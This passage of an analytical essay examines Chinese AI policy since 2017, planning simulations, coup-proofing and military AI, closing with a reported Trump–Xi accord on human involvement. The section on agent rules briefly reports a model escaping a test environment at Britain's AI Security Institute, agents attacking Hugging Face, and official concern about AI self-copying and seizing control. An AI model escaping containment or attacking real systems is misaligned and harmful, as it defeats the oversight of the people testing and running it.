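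Research among Chinese citizens does not fit the picture of constant scoring either. In a 2018 online survey of 2,209 people, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that about 80 percent approved of social credit, but only about 7 percent knew they were part of a local government scheme. In interviews for *Accepting but not engaging with it* (2022), Li and Kostka found that many citizens accepted local schemes without taking an active part. In an experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao, Chinese students' support for the system fell when they were told about its potential for repression.

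China's social credit system uses less AI than its reputation suggests. Vincent Brussee's 2023 book *Social Credit* describes a fragmented system that relies much more on lists and ordinary administration than on clever algorithms. The system is therefore weak evidence either way about whether AI can steer a society.

### Fairer tests of planning

Simulations can compare planners with markets, but their designers can easily determine the result by accident. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, built an artificial economy of 150 sectors in which a planner had an average welfare loss of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a market. He explains that this does not show planning is superior, because the planner knew which inputs each industry needed and the firms did not use that information. In addition, about 41 percent of sectors in a typical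 run had no firm, and the program set the planner's rights violations to zero. He proposes giving both sides the same technology, fitting the model to real data and having independent teams look for flaws in it. A good test would also include firms that invent products and officials who lie.

Real trials could be simpler. A city could switch its AI traffic control on and off in randomly chosen weeks and publish journey times collected by a company with no stake in the result. For neighbourhood services, independent inspectors could visit the sites of a random sample of closed complaints and check whether problems such as leaking pipes were fixed.

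Electricity may offer the best test of economic planning. Chinese officials long decided how many hours each power station would run, but since 2017 several provinces have been trying out markets in which prices change through the day. Researchers could give a modern AI planner the same information those markets had, then compare the cost and reliability of its schedules with the markets' results. If the planner did better, that would show it can allocate a familiar product with one main measure of success. To support Ma's larger prediction, it would also have to foresee demand for products nobody had yet thought of making.

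## What China's AI policy since 2017 shows about control and growth

Since 2017, China's government has repeatedly had to decide how much freedom to give AI companies, although it has not tried to plan the whole economy with AI. If political control and growth conflict, those decisions should show which the party puts first, and when. In the Carnegie Endowment's July 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan proposed that the party loosens its hold on AI companies when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong.

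A government that feels behind in technology needs its companies and cannot risk frightening their investors, while one that feels strong may think it can withstand the economic harm from stricter rules. The state of the economy matters for the same reason, and until 2025 it mostly rose and fell with Chinese leaders' confidence in the country's technology. The hypothesis requires only that these leaders believe control slows growth, whether or not they are right.

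| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | The economy | Policy towards AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind and catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Subsidies and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in some fields | Growth of 2.3 percent in 2020 and 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
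| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022 and 5.4 percent in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Near the frontier after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak, with venture capital for AI start-ups down by almost half in a year | Still unclear in July 2025 |

Singer and Sheehan already knew how the first three periods had turned out, so those periods illustrate their idea more than they test it. Beijing's actions since July 2025 are a fairer test. The second column is also partly guesswork, because outsiders often infer Chinese leaders' confidence from the same policies it is supposed to explain.

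### Two periods before ChatGPT

China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. The science ministry coordinated the work, cities competed for companies with subsidies and research parks, and the internet regulator, the CAC, played little part. The plan also drew on an existing state investment system. Chinese governments set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan steered this money towards AI, including in inland provinces that private investors neglected. China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when the American share was 38 percent. China had only about 9 percent of the deals, so a few very large investments account for much of its share of the funding.

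The hypothesis predicts light rules in a country that feels behind. But the United States also had few AI rules in those years, and it felt ahead. Governments usually regulate a technology some time after companies start selling it. The party was also not permissive where it saw a political or moral threat. In April 2018 regulators closed a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, a company whose software chose what each user saw. Its founder apologised in public and promised to expand his team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

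The crackdown that began in 2020 is better evidence of a change. Regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba, days before it was due. They fined Alibaba 2.8 billion dollars for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. The CAC, by then the dominant regulator, wrote two sets of AI rules. From March 2022 platforms had to let users switch off personalised recommendations, register their algorithms and promote "positive energy", a requirement too vague to enforce. From January 2023 companies offering deepfake tools had to label the results and check users' identities. Singer and Sheehan link the regulators' assertiveness to the success of Chinese facial recognition, which persuaded many in the party that strict rules would do little harm.

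That may explain why the party thought it could risk a crackdown, but it explains less about why the party wanted one. The crackdown also nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry and limited children to three hours of online games a week, and neither required confidence in AI. Xi was pursuing "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality, and the party was preparing for its hundredth anniversary.

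In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, the Politburo promised to end its "rectification" of internet platforms. Lockdowns were damaging the economy, but Chinese leaders had no new reason to doubt their AI companies, so the weak economy alone seems to have been enough to loosen policy. The Cyberspace Administration of China continued to regulate, however, and issued its deepfake rules that November.

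### The generative AI rules of 2023

ChatGPT reached China at a bad time for the government. The United States had just restricted sales of advanced chips, protests against the lockdowns had broken out in several cities, and youth unemployment was rising toward 21.3 percent. Officials temporarily stopped publishing the unemployment figure after it reached that level.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI. They required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and required the models' output to be true and accurate. No developer could have complied, because a language model learns from billions of pages, including novels, jokes and scientific papers that later proved wrong, and produces sentences that nobody has checked. The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a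 model that had produced forbidden content.

Chinese scholars held round tables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu, which had released its chatbot to invited users just a month before the draft, was particularly active. Before the end of April, the Politburo called on officials to take the development of AGI seriously and create good conditions for innovation, while guarding against the risks.

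The final rules, published in July as "interim measures", require developers to take "effective measures" to improve their data and the accuracy of their output. A company can show an inspector that it filtered its data, but it could never have shown that all its model's output was true. The July text also leaves out the three-month deadline and the draft's own scale of fines, and it exempts models that companies develop without offering to the public in China. It keeps the bans on content that threatens the party. Services able to influence public opinion still have to pass a security assessment and register through a system the CAC had created for recommendation algorithms. Technical standards later made these duties more specific, for example by requiring the bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

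The list of signatories had also changed. The CAC signed first and the NDRC, the planning commission responsible for economic growth, signed second, ahead of five other ministries and agencies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the order of signatures partly reflects a body's influence and affects its budget and its officials' careers. The NDRC was also trying to make other regulators assess the economic effects of new rules in advance. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in the title of her analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

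This episode is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The NDRC's signature is stronger evidence than the changes in the text, because the NDRC had signed neither the rules on recommendation algorithms nor those on deepfakes. The changes might be routine, since many governments publish a strict draft and soften it after complaints.

But the April draft fits the hypothesis poorly. It appeared more than four months after ChatGPT, when Beijing already knew its companies were behind. Singer and Sheehan explain that the regulators at first followed their established habits. If so, the CAC stayed as strict as before, but feeling behind made other people in the system willing and able to overrule it. That takes time and might not happen if those people were weaker.

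### Rules at home after DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, confidence in Chinese AI recovered but the economy did not. The hypothesis therefore gives no clear prediction for this period, as Singer and Sheehan recognise. They saw early signs of tightening and expected a stronger economy to bring more. The period can still show whether confidence or growth matters more. Rules should have become stricter since 2025 if confidence does, and stayed loose if growth does.

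Renewed confidence after R1 cannot have caused the labelling rules or the national digital identity, because the drafts of both came before R1, though it may have discouraged anyone from softening them. The labelling rules, which regulators adopted in March 2025 and enforced from September, looked like tightening. They require companies to put a visible notice on AI-generated text, images and sound, and a second, hidden label in the file's data. But the CAC had published the draft in September 2024, four months before R1, and its deepfake rules already required some labels. The national digital identity gives the government more information about internet users and gives companies less. Its draft dates from July 2024.

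AI Plus suggests the opposite. Chinese leaders announced the programme at an economic conference in 2024, before R1, and the State Council issued guidelines for it in August 2025. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* gives its main targets as a "penetration rate" for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets reward use regardless of what it achieves, and a new phone with an AI assistant may count. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* (2026) says that by December 2026 the industry ministry was reporting that over 30 percent of large industrial companies used AI and that the country had more than 6,600 AI companies. From Hong Kong, etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：出台配套文件加快人工智能落地，加快建設具身智能訓練基礎設施* (2026) reported that the NDRC said in May it was preparing further measures to speed up adoption and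 would press state-owned companies to open up valuable uses.

A government worried about growth would do this, but a confident one might too, since there is little point in spreading a technology that does not work. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer treats the programme as a live experiment that other countries could learn from, including about how rapid adoption affects jobs.

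The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 and the revised Cybersecurity Law each combine promotion with oversight, so they offer little evidence of whether control or growth comes first. In its recommendations for the plan, the party asked for better AI laws, standards and ethical norms alongside faster technological progress. The law, in force since January 2026, supports basic AI research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. Both are so general that their effect depends on the rules ministries write under them.

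China's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026 and are much more specific. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) summarises the draft that the CAC published in December 2025. Providers would have to notice when a user seemed addicted or in extreme distress and offer help, if necessary by having a person take over the conversation. They would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services, and providers would have to tell an elderly user's emergency contact about threats to the user's life or property. The draft also required content to follow "core socialist values", and services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

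These rules tighten control over companies at a time of confidence. But California also has a law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, that requires precautions against suicide and regular reminders to children to take a break. Two very different governments adopted similar rules within months of each other, most likely because people have begun to form attachments to chatbots. Only the parts that California lacks, the socialist values and the political side of the security assessments, could support the hypothesis, but the CAC has put similar clauses in its rules in every period.

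The latest proposal, 12 draft measures that the National Data Administration published in November 2026, would make it easier for companies to train AI on other people's data. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that a company could reduce or avoid liability by showing that it had followed the law and taken "reasonable and necessary measures" against harmful output. The draft still forbids content that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values. But requirements have loosened considerably since April 2023, when the CAC wanted guaranteed accuracy, and Chinese models have become stronger over the same period. This is hard to reconcile with confidence being the main influence on policy.

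### Keeping people and models in the country

Since 2025, China has tightened control most clearly over what may leave the country. This began with the reported limits on DeepSeek's investors and staff. Chinese authorities also told leading AI researchers that year to avoid visiting the United States.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that founders, researchers and executives at private companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba needed official approval for any foreign trip. China has long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies. Officials were now choosing whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, according to the Straits Times' copy of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. In September the requirement was extended to the spouses and children of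 some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a second Bloomberg report. The same account says the CAC was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot had passed users' questions to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic.

Companies can be as mobile as engineers. Manus, which makes AI agents, started in China and moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. In April 2026, Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. It also kept two of the founders from leaving China (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

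Observers disagree about what these travel limits reveal. Bloomberg described them as an attempt to protect Chinese technology and catch up with the United States. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, the AI researcher Niusha Shafiabady said that China was not purely "trying to catch up" but might be protecting capabilities it already had. Singer and Sheehan would expect tighter control if China was protecting a strong position, and looser control if it was trying to catch up. Yet a country that felt weak would have just as much reason to stop its few good engineers from leaving for American salaries, so the ban doesn't show whether Beijing felt strong or weak.

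The export controls that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026 are more revealing. The draft adds 40 technologies to a list of restricted exports, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that.
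- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The last condition could catch a small model that came tenth in a single ranking. Other items would ban exports altogether, such as exports of AI that is very good at attacking computer systems or was trained on the most sensitive class of data. Companies had to register such exports immediately, while the ministries were still collecting comments. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier versions of the list. Transferring ownership to a foreigner would also count as an export, so a company could not escape the rules by moving to Singapore, as Manus did.

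One consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* said the draft curbs target industries "where China holds a growing edge". A government has less reason to restrict exports that nobody wants, so this looks like the behaviour of a country that feels strong. The ministry itself said the curbs were meant to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

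Beijing also tried not to damage the open models that have made Chinese AI popular abroad. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the licensing will only add paperwork or become a new way to control open AI. Even automatic licences would give the ministry a record of what companies were about to release, and the ministry could later tighten approval.

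Most of these measures keep engineers, companies and model weights out of American hands and have little to do with what Chinese citizens can read or say, so they serve state power more than political control. An exception is the restriction on translation software for languages spoken in China, which ChinaTalk puts among the controls for state security. Since 2025, control over technology leaving the country has become much tighter, while control over content at home has changed fairly little. Singer and Sheehan instead group the two together, counting limits on DeepSeek's staff and labels on AI images as signs of the same impulse.

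Rivalry may explain the first of these better than confidence does. Beijing added algorithms to its export control list in 2020, after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it to Americans. The 2026 draft followed Meta's attempt to buy Manus. In both cases, an American company stood to acquire Chinese technology.

### Rules on agents and loss of control

China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents promote growth as much as they restrict it. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued them to carry out AI Plus. People's Daily's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists 19 intended uses, from scientific research to social governance. City News Service describes a tiered system in which agents in healthcare and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration and product recalls, while low-risk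 sectors will rely on self-regulation. Each agent is to have a digital identity so that officials can trace it.

Seven national standards followed in June, covering how agents identify themselves, find one another and use outside tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). Common standards help companies sell agents that work together and help the state see which agent did what. In July, authorities began to build a safety benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and invented facts (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A mandatory safety standard for agents is also in preparation. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Outlook India that it would be the first of its kind in the world (*AI ‘Breaking Loose’*).

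The guidelines also require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. This concern does not follow the cycle, because The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces it to a safety framework of September 2024, when China still felt behind. The framework did not rule out that an AI could copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

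Fear of losing control of AI seems to depend on what AI systems can do, regardless of who built them. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 1 September a senior CAC official warned about frontier models that escape such environments and attack real systems. A regulator could have that concern whether its country was ahead or behind in AI.

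### A general AI law that has not arrived

Before ChatGPT, when China was confident about AI, Chinese officials and scholars discussed a comprehensive AI law. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the government delayed it and relied on smaller changes to existing rules. The delay fits the hypothesis well.

By the same logic, China should have revived the law after DeepSeek, but so far the government has only made promises. In March 2026 the justice minister said that the government would speed up "research" on AI legislation, according to WAM's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Two months later, in its plan for the year, the State Council promised faster "comprehensive legislation". But none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature was about AI, according to the translation in National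 Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised to speed up work on a national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified one. Wang offered companies transition periods and trials in which they could correct mistakes, but said they must disclose risks, incidents and security flaws, as reported in *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, from Vietnam's Báo Mới. Three days later, with the domestic law still pending, the legislature ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

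China has not passed a general AI law despite nearly two years of strong Chinese models, which suggests that a weak economy still restrains the party. Another possible explanation is that such a law has to divide powers among a dozen ministries, and they may not agree.

### Other explanations for the same record

Competition between ministries can explain why China tightens and loosens its AI policy at the same time, which a single cycle of tightening and loosening cannot. On this account, how strict the rules look depends on which agency writes them, with the CAC's stricter than the NDRC's. In six weeks of autumn 2026, the commerce ministry proposed to restrict AI exports, the NDRC promised a law, and the data administration proposed to reduce companies' liability. Each was doing its usual job. The industry ministry also has its own programme. Global Times' *China's top industry regulator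 issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* describes 17 tasks for joining AI to telecommunications, with goals for 2028 and 2030.

But someone decides which agency leads. The science ministry led in 2017, the CAC led in 2021 and the NDRC shared the lead from 2023, and those changes followed the periods that Singer and Sheehan describe. Competition between agencies may be how the party's changing priorities become rules, which would add to their account rather than contradict it.

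Local governments influence growth more than restrictions. Although many were deep in debt, they hurried to adopt AI after the 2017 plan, and later DeepSeek's models, because visible projects please Beijing and attract investors. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. These incentives explain why adoption surges after every central announcement, even if the leadership's attitude has barely changed. They cannot explain the export controls or the chatbot rules, which came from the central government. But provincial officials screened DeepSeek's investors, and officials proud of a famous local company may protect it without waiting for instructions.

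Companies influenced the rules in 2023, and they still help write softer ones. In November 2026 a research institute under the industry ministry led a voluntary pact on AI agents, with Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among its 20 founders. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, from stronger security to faster deployment in industry. Such a pact lets companies shape standards before they become compulsory. But the same companies could not stop the travel limits, and Manus could not save its sale. Companies seem to get their way when the state shares their goals, as it did in 2023, when both wanted growth. Their influence may therefore rise and fall with the party's confidence.

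Much of the rest is ordinary consumer protection, such as labels on fake images and limits on addictive chatbots. In China this is hard to separate from political control, because the same rule can serve both purposes. In September 2025 police announced they had detained a man in Taizhou, in eastern China, for using AI to invent a story that two officials had been punished for misconduct. Most countries would want to discourage a fabricated accusation like that. But police who can detain people for false stories about officials can also detain them for true ones, and in China the accused has no independent court to turn to.

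### How to test the cycle

Researchers could start by collecting every draft and final AI rule since 2017 and removing the dates. Chinese lawyers would then separately rate how strictly each text treated content, companies and exports. Researchers should date each rule by its first draft, since the labelling rules look like a response to DeepSeek only when dated by their adoption. They should measure confidence in technology from sources other than policy, such as what officials and party journals wrote about American models at the time. They would also score rules for industries that use little AI, such as tutoring, for comparison. If those rules tightened and loosened in the same months as the AI rules, the cause was general politics and not confidence in technology.

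Comparing drafts with final texts would be a better test, because the changes show what the government gives up after companies complain. The hypothesis predicts large concessions in 2023 and smaller ones in 2021 and after 2025. The final export list will be another case. If the ministries drop the top-ten condition or raise the limit of two trillion parameters while the economy is still weak, growth probably matters more than confidence.

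Future events may test these explanations better than archives can, since the Politburo does not publish its minutes. If an American company released a model far better than any Chinese one, Singer and Sheehan's hypothesis predicts that Beijing would relax its demands on developers within months, as it did in 2023. If Beijing instead kept those demands and extended the travel limits to more engineers, fear of losing technology to a rival would be the better explanation. If the economy recovered while Chinese models stayed near the frontier, the party would again have both of the conditions it had in 2021, and the hypothesis predicts that it would issue stricter content rules and an actual draft of the AI law.

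## Does military rivalry make rulers hand decisions to AI?

China's export controls and travel limits keep its AI away from rivals, but they are weak evidence of how much AI its leaders want in their own army. Foreign pressure to adopt AI should be strongest in the armed forces, because a government whose army falls behind may lose a war. But an army that can beat an authoritarian ruler's foreign rivals can also overthrow him, which gives him a reason to hesitate about military AI that elected leaders mostly don't have.

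### How rulers weaken their own armies

Coup-proofing is whatever a regime does to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Plotters in Arab states attempted 55 coups between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Rulers, some of whom had come to power in coups themselves, learned to prevent further coups. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of their own sect, built a second army to counterbalance the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the officers and each other.

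They also trained their regular officers well, which can make a coup harder to keep secret. A skilled officer knows how much force he would need to defeat the second army, so he wants many units on his side before he moves, and each extra conspirator makes discovery more likely.

The 1973 war against Israel shows the harm this can do. Shortly before it, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria gave them to reserve divisions and the president's Republican Guard. The Syrian troops who attacked first had surprise and a careful plan but not the best tanks, which went into battle later, in desperate attacks under worse conditions. Coordination can suffer too. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

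In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge attributes such failures to how armies promote officers, train, arrange command and handle information. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, limits joint training and makes commanders ask permission for small decisions. Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these practices in certain units late in his war with Iran, and those units then fought much better. In the article *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2018), Talmadge argues that these practices vary with the threats a regime faces at home and abroad. A ruler with a dangerous neighbour therefore does not always build the strongest army he can, because he may fear his own generals more.

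Coup-proofing does not remove rulers' fear of a coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* covers coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and finds that sophisticated measures help rulers stay in office longer, but the general risk of a coup stays high, which gives rulers good reason to look for better protection.

### Why a ruler might want machines

Loyal people are scarce, as Quinlivan calculated for Syria. Alawites, the religious minority to which the ruling family belonged, made up 12 percent of the population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of Syrians, so even if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have had only 13.7 Alawites per 1,000 inhabitants. Keeping order by force in Northern Ireland took about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants.

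If drones and software let each loyal man do the work of one and a half men, an all-Alawite force could reach the Northern Irish level. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, so each of its men would have had to do the work of more than 140. A ruler who trusts a smaller group gains more from machines but needs more capable ones.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested in *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) that autocrats might find autonomous weapons especially attractive because a machine can replace a conscript who might desert or an officer who might plot. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, adds that a ruler has to keep paying police and militias for their loyalty but would not have to pay machines. This argument is close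 to Amodei's fear of repression that does not need willing people to carry it out, but it also concerns soldiers who fight abroad.

### Why he might refuse them

Machines could also make a coup easier. Whoever controls a drone swarm's passwords and software updates controls the swarm, and that may be a handful of engineers. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5 percent chance of informing on the others. A plot that needs 60 officers has about a 5 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs only five engineers has a 77 percent chance. A ruler could require several agencies to approve each order, but this would bring back the slow command that made coup-proofed armies weak. A foreign enemy might also be able to take over the swarm by breaking into the system, without help from conspirators.

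Speed is another problem for the ruler. Autonomous weapons help most when they act before anyone has time to ask permission, but an insecure ruler keeps control of his army by requiring it to ask.

A ruler can accept some kinds of military AI and refuse others. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI with electricity rather than with a particular weapon, as Ding and Dafoe later did. A ruler could buy AI that brings him more information and carries his orders further, and refuse AI that lets units fight without him. Whether he can be this selective depends on the enemy, because weapons that wait for orders may never fire if the enemy can jam the army's radios.

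### What China's military writes

The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentised warfare" for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. In its theory, this kind of war follows mechanised war, fought with tanks and aircraft, and "informatised" war, in which networks link them. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. At the 2022 party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

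AI may appeal to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) partly because the PLA doubts its own officers. For about a decade, its newspapers have printed complaints about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or cope with surprises. Software that suggests a plan would help such a commander more than an experienced one.

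The party also has political doubts about them. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the Chinese state. Political officers serve alongside commanders, and party committees make important decisions collectively. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its joint staff. The PLA's newspaper accused them of trampling on Xi's authority over the army. Their fall left Xi with one other member on a commission that once had seven. A leader who trusts his generals so little fits Horowitz's description of someone who would want machines, but he is also unlikely to let a few generals control a system that could move the whole army.

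### What it buys and what it uses

Two studies from CSET show what PLA units have been trying to buy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). More than 1,500 organisations won at least one contract. State defence groups and research institutes were the leading winners, but many private companies and universities won contracts too. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The products requested include decision aids, unmanned vehicles and software that finds targets. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models.

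These records cover only the purchases the PLA is willing to publish, which leaves out the most sensitive ones. A contract does not show whether the product works or whether any commander trusts it. Still, with so many buyers and sellers, it is hard to argue that the party is keeping AI out of the army.

Evidence from exercises is thinner. The South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that researchers at a PLA college had built an AI commander, which held the top post in computer war games but was confined to the laboratory. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system based on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and said human planners would need 48 hours. Developers have a strong incentive to publish such numbers, which measure the speed of planning but not its quality. In January 2026 state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised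 more than 200 drones.

Outsiders know least about what the PLA has fielded. It displayed unmanned aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade didn't show whether any of them can choose their own targets. The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese forces, published that December, describes interest in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns. The Pentagon, however, is an adversary and uses the Chinese threat to justify its budget. Public sources contain no good evidence that the PLA lets software choose and attack targets without human approval, though such permission could remain secret for years.

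The doctrine is ambitious and the purchases are real, but the evidence is weaker for uses closer to letting a machine make decisions in battle.

### The PLA's own doubts

Some of the delay may have technical causes. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviews dozens of articles in which Chinese defence experts discuss obstacles to the PLA's use of AI. They worry that the PLA has too little useful data. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. The experts also worry that the PLA's sensors and networks are not good enough and that an enemy could attack them. They doubt that the PLA can test AI systems properly, or that officers will trust advice they cannot explain.

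All of these articles predate DeepSeek's R1. Better language models may have eased some of the worries since then, but they do not supply military data such as recordings of American submarines.

Political control could make the data problem worse. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) stresses the institutional context of military automation, meaning the organisation that supplies a system with data and acts on its output. A coup-proofed army is poorly suited to this because its agencies keep secrets from each other and it has its own version of the dictator's information problem. The system also depends on reports from the officers a ruler most wants to replace.

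This evidence does not prove that fear of a coup is holding back Chinese military AI. Cautious engineers in a democracy would raise nearly all the same objections about data and testing. Chinese military writers often insist that people must stay in charge of machines, as do Western officers. Comparing China with other countries helps separate the effects of regime type from those of rivalry.

### The United States and Russia

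The American military has never staged a coup, yet it is moving quickly towards autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision before every shot. According to CSET, an army corps using Maven, an AI system for finding targets, needed about 20 people for targeting work that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. In September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills in war, and that Congress has passed neither. The Replicator programme promised thousands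 of autonomous systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered only hundreds.

Russia is an authoritarian state fighting a large war. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if an enemy strike killed the leadership. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, Russia has put computers on some drones so that they can recognise targets by themselves. Ukrainian military intelligence described one such model, the V2U, in 2025. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenaries, a force outside the regular army, mutinied and marched towards Moscow. The Kremlin broke up Wagner and promised heavy weapons to the National Guard, whose commander is a former bodyguard of Putin. Putin had just seen how dangerous armed men could be, and he responded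 by turning to others he trusted more, although machines could not have done the National Guard's job in 2023.

Ukraine, whose government was freely elected, has responded to jamming in the same way as Russia. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight can raise its chance of hitting the target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Neither army can easily give up an improvement that large.

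War seems to explain this kind of delegation better than regime type does. The delegation also supports the structural view more strongly than most uses of AI do, since both armies can see the advantage within weeks. But letting AI steer a drone for its last few hundred metres hands over only a small decision. Neither Russia nor the United States is known to have let AI decide when to start a war or use nuclear weapons. The argument that rivalry makes rulers hand over decisions is good for choices that take seconds but weak for those on which a ruler's own survival depends.

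### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI to the television channel CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his account of it: people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Later in the interview he put it differently, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

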